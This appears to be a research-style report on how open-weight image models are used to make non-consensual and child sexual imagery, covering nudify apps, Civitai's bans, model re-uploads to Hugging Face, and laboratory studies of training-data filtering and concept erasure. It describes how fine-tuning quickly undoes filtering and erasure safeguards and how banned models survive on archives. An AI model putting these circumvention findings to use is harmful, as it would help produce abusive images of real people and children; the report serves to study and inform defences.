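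The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harm, found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to "nudify" apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Some of those users may not have made an image.

Customers do some of the advertising for commercial nudifying apps. In six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, Medeiros and colleagues found 1,543 users who mentioned such an app, and two-thirds of them had posted a referral link. Some apps give customers free credits for referring others. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned an app contained the word "consent".

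These counts don't cover which models the apps run on, so they can't be used to measure how much of the problem comes from open weights. Models do have at least one direct route from hubs to apps. Wang and colleagues found that two companies that run models for other developers had 3,930 listings for models in their census. Developers can build an app on a listed model without handling its weights.

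Closed models also contribute to the harm. On the anonymous forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, xAI's closed model, Grok, accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that people used Grok to make three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. "Sexualised" covers more than nudity, so the figure isn't comparable with the forum counts, but it shows that a popular closed service with weak safeguards can cause harm on a scale that no single variant is known to have reached.

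### What the abuse figures measure

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse imagery, is the usual source for trends in AI-generated material of this kind. Cui and colleagues cite, in connection with the foundation, a March 2026 Guardian headline stating that the amount found online had surged in 2025. The amount found depends on how much exists and on how many people are looking, where they look and how well they recognise AI-generated pictures. Old pictures also stay in circulation, so the total can grow even if people make new ones at a steady rate.

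In the United States, companies and members of the public report suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline. In 2025 it received more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate child abuse images from text prompts or uploaded pictures, according to Medeiros and colleagues. The figure covers attempts, so it can include ones that a safeguard blocked, and one user could account for several reports. If more companies begin checking prompts, the number will rise even if users behave as before.

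The figure is also weak evidence about open-weight models. Companies can report only the prompts they see, and they don't see the prompts of someone running Stable Diffusion on a home computer. Reports of this kind therefore come mostly from hosted services, and a comparison based on them would make open-weight models look safer than they are.

Evidence about victims depends less on such monitoring. Medeiros and colleagues cite nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where, since 2023, students have used AI to make sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 identified victims. These are only the cases that became public, but surveys can also pick up others. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. However, hundreds of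 students can hear about the same picture, and a single survey can't show a trend.

The amount of abusive imagery has very likely increased. Before 2022 hardly anyone could make a convincing intimate image of an acquaintance, and in early 2026 users of one forum were posting nearly 600 abusive items a day. The size of the increase is unknown, and the growth in reports is not a good estimate of it.

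Some of the harm began in the training data, before anyone modified the models. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. LAION withdrew its datasets, cleaned them and released them again, as Wagner and Cetinic recount. This could help developers of future models, but it did not change the models that people had already trained and downloaded.

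The finding doesn't establish how much those images contributed to the models' abilities, because models can also combine concepts they learned separately. Wagner and Cetinic add that cleaning the big datasets has little effect on variants, because their makers train them on small collections of their own, which they rarely disclose. Among the popular Civitai models whose training captions the researchers could read, 5.6% had captions with terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors.

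### What public hubs hide

The celebrity variants on Civitai had about 5,300 downloads for every account that uploaded one. Few enough people make these models that deterring the most active could make a difference, but most of the makers on the forums are anonymous.

Even the number of makers is a minimum, because hubs show only what people publish. On the anonymous board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, one user said members had begun making private LoRAs of celebrities after Civitai's ban. Others shared their more extreme images in encrypted groups, which the researchers could not observe.

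The most serious abuse is the hardest to see on public model hubs. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants on Civitai made to produce realistic pictures of minors, but the Partnership on AI's case study describes communities of offenders that relied on variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The absence of such variants from Civitai suggests that the site enforces its rule against them, but is little evidence of whether they exist.

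Counting variants will also become less informative. A celebrity LoRA leaves a public record with a name, a date and a download count, but newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph, so there is no model of that person to upload or count. The number of celebrity LoRAs could fall while more people become targets.

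## What happened when hubs removed models

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and by mid-July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still seems to have made many of the others harder to get. Researchers can compare what people did before and after removals like this one, although several other things changed in the same weeks.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

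In late August 2024, Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including the base model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Software that fetched the model from Runway's original page stopped working until someone changed the address. But other accounts had copies of the same files, and the licence allowed anyone to distribute them.

The three million monthly downloads that Hawkins and colleagues recorded for version 1.5 came more than two years after its release, when Runway had already withdrawn it. Automated programs can download a model repeatedly, so far fewer people may have been involved. Still, the withdrawal can't have done much to limit access.

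Version 1.5 was probably the hardest image model to withdraw. Thousands of variants and many ordinary programs depended on it, so people with no interest in abuse had good reasons to keep it available. A LoRA of one person has far fewer users, so removing it might work better.

### From new rules to a ban in thirty days

Civitai's first ban, in August 2024, was narrower. It prohibited paid requests for models or pictures of real people, but some requests continued. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the site's notice allowing only non-sexual pictures of real people appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

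Payment companies then began to press for stricter rules. On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but stopped users from earning money with those models and made them harder to find.

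This did not satisfy the company that handled Civitai's card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May, and that users would then be unable to buy the site's virtual currency or start new memberships.

On the same day, Civitai announced it was removing all models and images of real people. Civitai said the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be complete that week (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law signed four days earlier. The US law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

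Pressure from payment companies explains the timing better than the laws do. Civitai needed a new payment provider within days, whereas the US law concerns publishing images. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images. The laws may still have mattered indirectly, by making payment companies more cautious.

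The ban also covered only part of what people used. Civitai had long hosted both models of real people and models of sexual acts, but prohibited users from combining them to make intimate images of someone. Maiberg watched people in online groups download both kinds and combine them on their own computers. After May 2025 Civitai no longer offered models of real people, but it kept most of the sexual models. It also had no obvious way to enforce the ban for people who aren't famous, because an automated system can't recognise a face it has no record of.

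### Where the banned models went

Earlier in May, after Civitai reported pressure from its payment company, some users had set up a project to save the site's models. The project had over 100 members by late May, but Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than they expected, before the group had finished. One member told the group that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". In a separate group devoted to intimate images, a prolific maker complained that the removals "really affect me".

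404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the project's members saved these models by downloading them from Civitai and uploading them to Hugging Face. Their organised effort sped up after Civitai announced the ban.

Civitai hosted 34,439 celebrity variants at the end of 2024, by Hawkins and colleagues' count, so the 5,000 are about 15% of that collection. The true share that survived is unknown. Makers had uploaded more variants by May, which would lower it, and copies on private disks or other sites would raise it. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* also stresses that the ban had no effect on models people had already downloaded. The archivists may have saved the most popular models first, in which case that 15% could meet much more than 15% of the demand.

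Other users moved to Tensor.Art, another model-sharing hub, according to 404 Media (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that on 11 July, seven weeks after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment companies. Payment companies can influence only the sites that need them, though, and sites can look for other income. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) lists Civitai among the platforms that turned to cryptocurrency after losing ordinary payment services.

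Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but the re-uploaded models were still there more than a week after the news report. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, then sent the company the addresses of the models it had examined, including one meant for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them but left others up, and it had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the collection. A spokesperson asked people to report such content, but did not answer when asked whether the company looked for it on its own.

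The model of the actress had been online for almost five months, so someone had uploaded it before Civitai's ban. Hugging Face was therefore hosting such models before the archivists arrived.

A year later, after the AI Forensics audit, Hugging Face faced similar questions about its browser-based tools. A letter on the Joint Economic Committee's website says the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopted safeguards, and asks how many tools the company had removed.

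Some of the trade in models may also have shifted to forums. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, LoRAs and related resources on an anonymous forum rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban may have caused the rise. Their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't be used to compare mentions before and after it.

### What the archives kept

The census by Wang and colleagues shows how copying works on a larger scale among models that their makers advertise for prohibited or restricted uses. The most important site is an archive with no published content policy. It lists models from other hubs and links to copies of the files, many of them on Hugging Face.

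The archive's listings jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The archive held 61.87% of the census listings dated April 2025, and 78.91% of the archive's share were added on 24 April and came from Civitai. Civitai itself had 451 new listings that month, which implies that the archive added more than 570 on 24 April.

Every listing on the archive is a copy from another hub, and hundreds appeared in a day, so the archive's operators or volunteers probably copied them in bulk. Wang and colleagues describe these listings as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced makers' choice of platform, but the listings could have appeared without the makers doing anything. The ban on real people can't have been the cause, because Civitai announced it a month later.

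Three other figures from the census are easy to misread.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 40.76% mirrored | 9,760 of 23,947 listings that a hub copied from elsewhere | How many different models have a copy, since originals and copies count separately |
| 11.99% available after a ban | 997 of the archive's 8,318 listings, all removed from Civitai | How many removed models have no surviving copy |
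| 451 new listings on Civitai in April 2025, 446 in May | Models for every kind of prohibited or restricted use | Whether uploads of real people fell |

As a share of the whole census, the 997 models that outlasted a ban are about 4%, not 12%.

Uploads stayed nearly constant, so the April rules did not drive makers in general away from Civitai. This is unsurprising because the rules covered a few themes, while most models in the census were for other sexual content or copyrighted characters. The totals are also very weak evidence about the effect of the ban on real people, because only 935 of the 23,947 listings offered a real person's likeness. At that rate, about 18 of April's 451 uploads would have been of real people, and blocking them all would barely have changed the total. The ban also came only eight days before the end of May, so it had little time to affect that month's uploads.

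Cui and colleagues studied the models that users of an anonymous forum recommended to each other in early 2026. They collected 4,216 working links, of which 1,451 led to models that their makers described as sexual. One archive accounted for 98.7% of those. Of the models shared through it, 63.0% had disappeared from their original hub at least once but could still be downloaded.

That is good evidence that deleted models remain in use. But the researchers counted only working links, so a model that vanished everywhere would not be in their data, and the 63% can't be read as the share of deleted models that survive.

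### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Removals are meant to reduce the number of people who appear in abusive images, but a simple count before and after can't measure that effect, because the number might have been rising anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined two other events in spring 2025 with a method that tries to account for such trends. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it almost certain to become law. On 5 May, a large site for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers treated the two as a single event and studied what happened on three forums that stayed open.

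Their method, synthetic control, builds a comparison from groups that the event should not have affected. Here the comparison groups were sections of the same forums for ordinary pornography. The researchers gave each one a weight, so that the weighted average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. They then used the same weights to estimate what would have happened without it:

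$$\text{estimated effect in week } t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j X_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, X_j the number in comparison section j, and w_j that section's weight. For example, suppose 60% of one section's post count plus 40% of another's matched the deepfake section's count until April. If that combination predicted 1,000 posts for a week in June and the deepfake section had 1,400, the effect would be 400 posts.

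Some gap will appear by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the target. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the largest ratio among 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. With only ten sections, the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the effect.

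The data run from November 2024 to September 2025, with 23 weeks after the event.

| Section | Typical posts a week | Weekly difference from the estimate | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forum, fakes and AI | about 1,500 | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Second forum, AI-generated | about 900 | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Second forum, fakes | about 200 | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
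| Second forum, celebrities | about 500 | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| Anonymous forum, requests | about 10,000 | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Three of the five sections showed a rise, and none showed a clear fall. The number of new contributors also rose in the two sections where the researchers could measure it reliably. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the request board, 86% asked for synthetic intimate images, so the rise there was mostly in requests for such images.

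Some users presumably came from the site that closed, but they can't easily account for the whole increase. That site averaged fewer than 140 posts a week, with 48,734 in about seven years. The increase on the first forum alone was more than five times that average. The closed site was probably busier than average in its last months, but the comparison suggests that activity grew overall.

It is much less clear that the law or the closure caused the growth. On the first forum, posts began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. Better tools are at least as plausible an explanation. Alibaba released the weights of its video model Wan in late February 2025, and Wan later became the main source of abusive videos on the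 anonymous forum. A new video model would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in the sections for ordinary pornography, and the method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the law and the closure.

The data from the other two forums also have problems. The second forum had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, and uploaders may have started using it for pictures they would once have labelled "celebrities". The anonymous forum was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, which makes its trend harder to compare.

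The study shows the combined shock was not enough to reduce posting on these forums. It is a weaker test of the law itself, because platforms had until May 2026 to set up the required removal process, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the three sites.

It is also only indirect evidence about removing models, because it measures how much people shared and requested images. Civitai's ban took effect less than four weeks after the House vote, so a sudden shortage of models might have caused a drop in posts that summer. No drop appeared, but makers could have kept using models they had already saved, or used video models that need only a photograph.

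### Whether removal is pointless once copies exist

Kamachee and colleagues argue that removing a model deters some people even when copies remain public, because people differ in skill and persistence, and every extra step makes some of them give up. Many of those who make intimate images of others are teenagers with little technical skill, and they may be especially easy to deter. Kamachee and colleagues therefore reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that once one copy is public, anyone can download it, so deleting the others only inconveniences legitimate users.

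Their evidence comes from online piracy. They cite Smith (2023), which concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, and Danaher and colleagues (2017), which found that people turned to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. In both cases, the pirated files were still online, but making them harder to find changed what some people did.

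This is a good answer to the claim that removal can have no effect, but a poor guide to how large the effect is. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who can't find a LoRA may turn to a commercial nudifying app, which takes even less skill. One person with a saved model can also make images for many others, so deterring beginners does little to protect the people they wanted to target if a skilled maker fills their requests instead.

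Skilled makers fill only some requests. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 96.3% of all requests for images or resources went unanswered. Many people who wanted such images evidently had not managed to make them, even though guides and models were easy to find. Being unable to make the images is much less of an obstacle on the request board that Cui and colleagues studied, where regular suppliers take orders.

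What happened to Civitai's models fits the argument that removal adds friction better than the claim that it is pointless. A prolific maker complained, the archivists lost thousands of models, and the known re-uploads were a fraction of the original collection. But friction also fades. Piracy enforcement worked by making files harder to find, and a good search tool reverses that. Transformer describes a public tool, first reported by 404 Media, that let anyone search the archived models on Hugging Face instead of hunting through badly labelled files.

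Stable Diffusion 1.5 was hardly any harder to get after its removal, because copies were on the same website under the same name. Most people looking for them had ordinary uses in mind.

Friction also protects some people more than others. Civitai's ban can help celebrities and influencers most, because most public LoRAs of real people imitate them. It would have done little for people who aren't famous, who were the subjects of most requests that Cui and colleagues recorded. Someone who targets a classmate needs only a photograph and a model that can draw naked bodies, and Civitai continued to host many such models.

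None of these studies measured whether the ban helped the people it was meant to protect. A direct test would compare the number of new abusive images of people depicted by models Civitai removed with the number for similar people who were never the subject of such a model.

Hubs could also remove copies more effectively than they have, because the copies are concentrated. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's Hugging Face links to 3,820 files, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. A third of the 942 collections that held these files contained more than 100 files each, and two held the same 9,982 files. Hugging Face relies mainly on users to notice and report such files, which is hard because four-fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one.

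Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, so that other hubs can recognise the same file even if it has no description. These fingerprints identify only exact copies, because even a small change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Sharing them would work well against people who archive models in bulk without altering them, but less well against a maker who retrains the model.

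## Laboratory tests of filtered training data

On Civitai, the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1 had 199 times as many sexual variants as the filtered Stable Diffusion 2, but the two versions differed in so many other ways that this gap doesn't show how much the filter did by itself. Creţu and colleagues isolated the effect of filtering by training pairs of image models that differed only in whether their training data had been filtered to remove pictures of children. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models".

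### How a model combines concepts it learned separately

Image models can produce a convincing photograph of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks, although their training data probably contained no such picture. Bradley (2025) gives this example in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* and notes that outsiders can't be sure, because the training data of large models is not public. Researchers therefore study this ability on small artificial datasets, where they know what the model was trained on.

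Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained a network on drawings of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data contained four of the eight possible combinations: a starting figure, such as a large red circle, and three others that each differed from it in one property. A large red triangle, for example, differs only in shape, so the network could learn shape separately from colour and size. The network eventually drew small blue triangles, which differ from every figure in the training data in at least two properties.

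This ability appeared suddenly, around the 40th pass through the data. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model. If the network has probability p of learning any one component in a given step, the probability that it has learned all n components after t steps is

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If three independent components are each 50% likely to be in place, the chance of having all three is 12.5%. Raising each to 90% raises that chance to 73%. A developer whose tests find no sign of a dangerous combination therefore can't assume that it will stay absent if someone trains the model further.

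Image models don't always learn to combine familiar elements in new ways. Bradley trained several models on pictures of one to three objects, then asked them for pictures with more. One model could place up to seven objects, while another, which received the positions in a different format, failed beyond three. In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on the instruction for that spot, so extra instructions did not interfere with one another. When Bradley restricted two of the failed models to work this way, both could place nine objects. Bradley also found signs of a similar separation in SDXL's internal features, rather than in individual pixels.

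This ability is why developers filter out one of the concepts and not just the images that combine them. According to Creţu and colleagues, child-safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Stability AI had removed the sexual images instead. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

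### A model trained without people

A developer could go further and remove all images of people from the training data. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *GLIDE* (2021), before Stable Diffusion existed, to find out how people might misuse an image model if its weights were public. They removed images of people, violent images and some hate symbols from a set of several hundred million images, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the rest.

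The researchers tuned their detector to miss fewer than 1% of pictures with people, and a check of 1,024 images found no misses. Testers who tried to trick the finished model into drawing people never got a recognisable human.

Nichol and colleagues did not report retraining the model on pictures of people, so the test covers only prompting. They also combined the model with CLIP, a separate OpenAI model trained on unfiltered data, which can steer an image toward a prompt. Together, the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions. But CLIP did about as well with another image model that was already public, so the filtered model added little to what a misuser could already do.

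Filtering left the model unable to draw people for any user. The filtered model also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on all the data. The filter had not targeted such symbols, and Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset was the cause. Creţu and colleagues asked whether a narrower filter could prevent abuse while preserving more of the model's abilities.

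### How many pictures the filter missed

The study first compared more than 20 ways of automatically detecting children in images. The best found 93.9% of the child images in a hand-labelled sample of CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million captioned pictures from the web. It also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. Part of the detector searched captions for fragments of words, so a search for "brat" also flagged captions containing "celebration". By the study's estimates, about three-quarters of the images that the filter removed had no child in them.

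The second dataset, LAION-Face, has 34.3 million pictures with faces. Running the most accurate detector on all of them would have cost an estimated $23,400 and taken 33 years if the detector checked one image at a time. Creţu and colleagues used a cheaper detector that found 87.3% of the child images. Their estimates imply that about 9,800 child images remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

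An imperfect filter could still work if the model needs many examples to learn a concept. Okawa and colleagues found such thresholds with their drawings, where about ten examples were enough to learn a colour but a shape took more. They suggest that developers might only need to reduce the number of examples below the threshold. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that text-to-image models need 200 to 600 images to imitate a particular face or art style.

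Nobody has measured the threshold for children as a category. If it were 600 images, a filter would have to find 99.6% of the child images in CC3M and 99.985% of those in LAION-Face. Larger datasets require more accurate filters, and commercial models train on billions of images.

### Counting attempts

Testing a model's ability to produce child abuse images would be illegal, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They gave each pair of models the same starting weights and trained them on the data in the same order. More than 1,100 people recruited online rated whether each picture matched its prompt.

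The study measures difficulty by Q, the number of attempts in its durability formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so Q is the smallest n for which

$$1 - (1-r)^n \geq \alpha$$

In the earlier example, r was 0.2 and α was 0.95, so the chance that every attempt fails must be 5% or less. That chance is about 5.5% after 13 attempts (0.8¹³) and about 4.4% after 14 (0.8¹⁴), so Q is 14.

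| Model and method | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on 1,000 pictures of children | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23%. When a model runs on a company's servers, extra attempts give the company more chances to notice what a user is doing, although the user can spread them over several accounts. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that closed models have this limited protection. On a home computer, each picture takes seconds, so 12 attempts take a few minutes at most.

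Fine-tuning undid most of the filter's effect in 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Filtering LAION-Face had taken eight processors nine days, or 1,728 GPU-hours, which is thousands of times more computing time. The filter also made no detectable difference when the researchers personalised the models to three young actors. That test was small, with ten pictures per actor from each model and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

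Children looked older in the filtered models' pictures. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. The attempt count doesn't reflect this change because a picture of anyone who looks under 18 counts as a success. Some of the filtered models' successes were probably teenagers who looked much like the young adults in the training data. Fine-tuning narrowed the age gap to about three years, so it restored the success rate more fully than the children's apparent age.

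### What small models and a stand-in can show

The models were much weaker than commercial ones. Each took about five days to train on four processors and produced pictures only 256 pixels wide. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well on bigger models, because more unwanted images slip through and the models are better at combining concepts. They note that users needed fewer attempts with the LAION-Face model than with the CC3M one. But LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and its filter missed twice the share of children, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

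Glasses are also much simpler to add than the content the filter is meant to prevent. They cover a small part of a face, and the unfiltered data probably included some children who wore them. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently with the real target, and that their test leaves out factors such as body poses. If the real combination is harder to produce, their counts understate how well filtering works. Researchers can't test this directly because the experiment would be illegal.

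### Filters that miss nothing

The filtered models had help from child images that the filter missed and from a text encoder that its developer had trained on unfiltered data. Creţu and colleagues therefore looked for a concept that a full-sized model could not have learned. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained.

No prompt the researchers tried produced Sprigatito, including 20 detailed descriptions with five attempts each. They then trained a LoRA on 200 pictures of the character, and 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses, by one researcher's count. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for kitten, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. This time 85 of 100 pictures were correct, although they also had to train the text encoder to get the glasses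 right consistently.

This answers the objection that only small models or leaky filters fail. It is a fairly easy case, though, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on images of cats and cartoons. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) removed a much broader category. They filtered out paintings, drawings and other art, then trained a model on the 9.1 million photographs that remained. They also used a text encoder trained only on text, so it had not learned from pictures of art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found about 70 that contained some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and no paintings.

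Ren and colleagues then trained LoRAs on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In a test of how well pictures matched an artist's style, people preferred the art-free model with these LoRAs to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76% of the time. They preferred it only 32% of the time to the strongest method for Stable Diffusion, which copies the style of a reference picture without further training. That method worked poorly on the model trained without art. The filter therefore hindered people who used the model without further training, but did little to stop those willing to train it. Ren and colleagues warn that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles.

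Fine-tuning doesn't always succeed. In one test by Okawa and colleagues, the training data led the model to confuse two properties, and it kept drawing small triangles when asked for circles. Fine-tuning on the missing examples either failed to correct this or made the model forget other things it had learned. The hobbyist whose first retrained SDXL could no longer draw an ice cream cone had a similar problem. But Okawa and colleagues deliberately built their dataset to mislead the model, and they caution against applying their results directly to large models. Fine-tuning worked in both of the tests that come closest to perfectly filtering a realistic image model's training data.

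### What happened to mothers and playgrounds

The filter also affected harmless pictures related to children. It made the LAION-Face model much worse at drawing playgrounds, but not the CC3M model, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures have no people in them, so enough empty playgrounds remained. Both filtered models could still draw mothers, but raters judged the women to be about 9 to 12 years older. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew mothers and other women more often as paintings or in other stylised ways.

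Part of this came from the detector's false positives. When Creţu and colleagues used more precise detectors, the mothers generated by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, but the CC3M model got worse at generating playgrounds. However accurate the detector is, removing images of children also removes some of the people and settings that appear with them.

A developer could easily overlook these changes. The researchers applied a standard measure of overall image quality to four sets of test images, and it showed a significant change in only two of eight comparisons. Stability AI learned about the damage to portraits in version 2.0 from user complaints. Testing pictures of each related subject separately might have revealed the damage before the release.

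### What people can do and what most people did

The laboratory tests and the counts from Civitai measure different things. Creţu and colleagues measured whether someone who keeps trying can get the unwanted picture. The amount of misuse also depends on how many people choose the model and how many of them bother to try. A filter can fail the laboratory test and still reduce misuse if enough people pick another model or give up.

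Kamachee and colleagues cite the study by Creţu and colleagues and accept that enough fine-tuning will always bring the filtered content back. The two teams mostly agree about what fine-tuning can do, but they have different users in mind. Creţu and colleagues describe offenders who already break the law, have technical skill and may share costs, so the limits of an average user don't apply to them. Kamachee and colleagues are thinking of beginners, whom an extra step might deter.

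"No protection" is nearly accurate for determined offenders, because an obstacle that takes minutes to overcome will not stop someone prepared to spend days. The experiment does not show whether it is accurate for everyone else, because the researchers did not observe ordinary users deciding whether to continue.

The usage comparison can't fill that gap by itself, because people abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 for nearly every purpose. The counts don't show whether the filter discouraged many people or hardly mattered because users had other reasons to stay with version 1.

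Fine-tuning could undo SDXL's data filtering, as the laboratory results would predict, and enough people liked the model to make the effort worthwhile. The need for fine-tuning therefore deters beginners only until someone else publishes a good variant.

Creţu and colleagues needed 1,000 images and 16 minutes, whereas the hobbyist who retrained SDXL used 6.7 million images and nearly six days. The laboratory test required only a recognisable picture from a small model, while the hobbyist wanted a high-quality model that other people would use. The laboratory figures are therefore closer to the minimum for getting any result, and the hobbyist's are closer to what it takes to make a version good enough to spread. Creţu and colleagues suggest that developers should aim to prevent pictures that offenders would find useful, rather than every picture that meets a definition. By that standard, the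 data and training time needed to undo a filter probably fall between the two.

Researchers could measure the effect on ordinary users without using harmful content. They could give one group a model that can draw Sprigatito and another group a model that can't, ask both groups to make pictures of it, and count how many people in the second group fine-tune the model, how many look for a ready-made LoRA and how many give up.

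## Laboratory tests of concept erasure

Concept erasure edits a finished model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content. Unlike filtering the training data, it lets the developer decide what to remove after training. Its inventors hoped the edits would be permanent, but in laboratory tests, short rounds of fine-tuning have brought back much of the erased content. In one case, the fine-tuning used only four photographs of a dog.

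### Editing instead of retraining

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later studies use as a benchmark. They wanted a way to fix, with little compute, problems that developers discover only after training. They reported that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. ESD takes 1,000 short training steps and needs only the name of the concept, with no collected images.

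It also seemed to have an advantage over output filters, because the change is in the weights and there is no separate program to switch off. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". But their main experiments tested the edited models with prompts, not with further training.

ESD uses two copies of the same model. One stays frozen, and the other is the copy that the developer edits and releases. Each training step works as follows:

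1. The editable copy starts drawing a picture of the unwanted concept, for example from the prompt "nudity", and stops partway.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the estimates is the prompt's effect on the picture.
3. The software subtracts that difference from the estimate made without the prompt. The result is the training target.
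4. The software adjusts the editable copy so that its own estimate, made with the prompt, moves closer to the target.

In symbols, the training pushes the editable copy toward

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

Here θ* is the frozen copy, θ the editable one, x_t the unfinished picture at noise level t, c the prompt, and η the strength of the edit. Suppose the frozen copy estimates one number in the grid as 0.5 without the prompt and 0.7 with it. If η is 1, the target is 0.5 − (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.3. After enough of these steps, a prompt for nudity steers the picture away from nudity.

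The developer also chooses which weights to edit. To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention weights, which connect the prompt to the picture, so the edit mostly took effect when a prompt named the artist. To remove nudity, they changed the other weights in the denoising network, because a model can draw naked people even when the prompt doesn't mention nudity.

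### What the first edits achieved

Gandikota and colleagues tested the edited model on 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 from the edited version, a fall of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on strictly filtered data, produced 417 such images. The 1,000-step edit apparently worked better than retraining the whole model, although version 2.0's different text encoder may also have affected its score.

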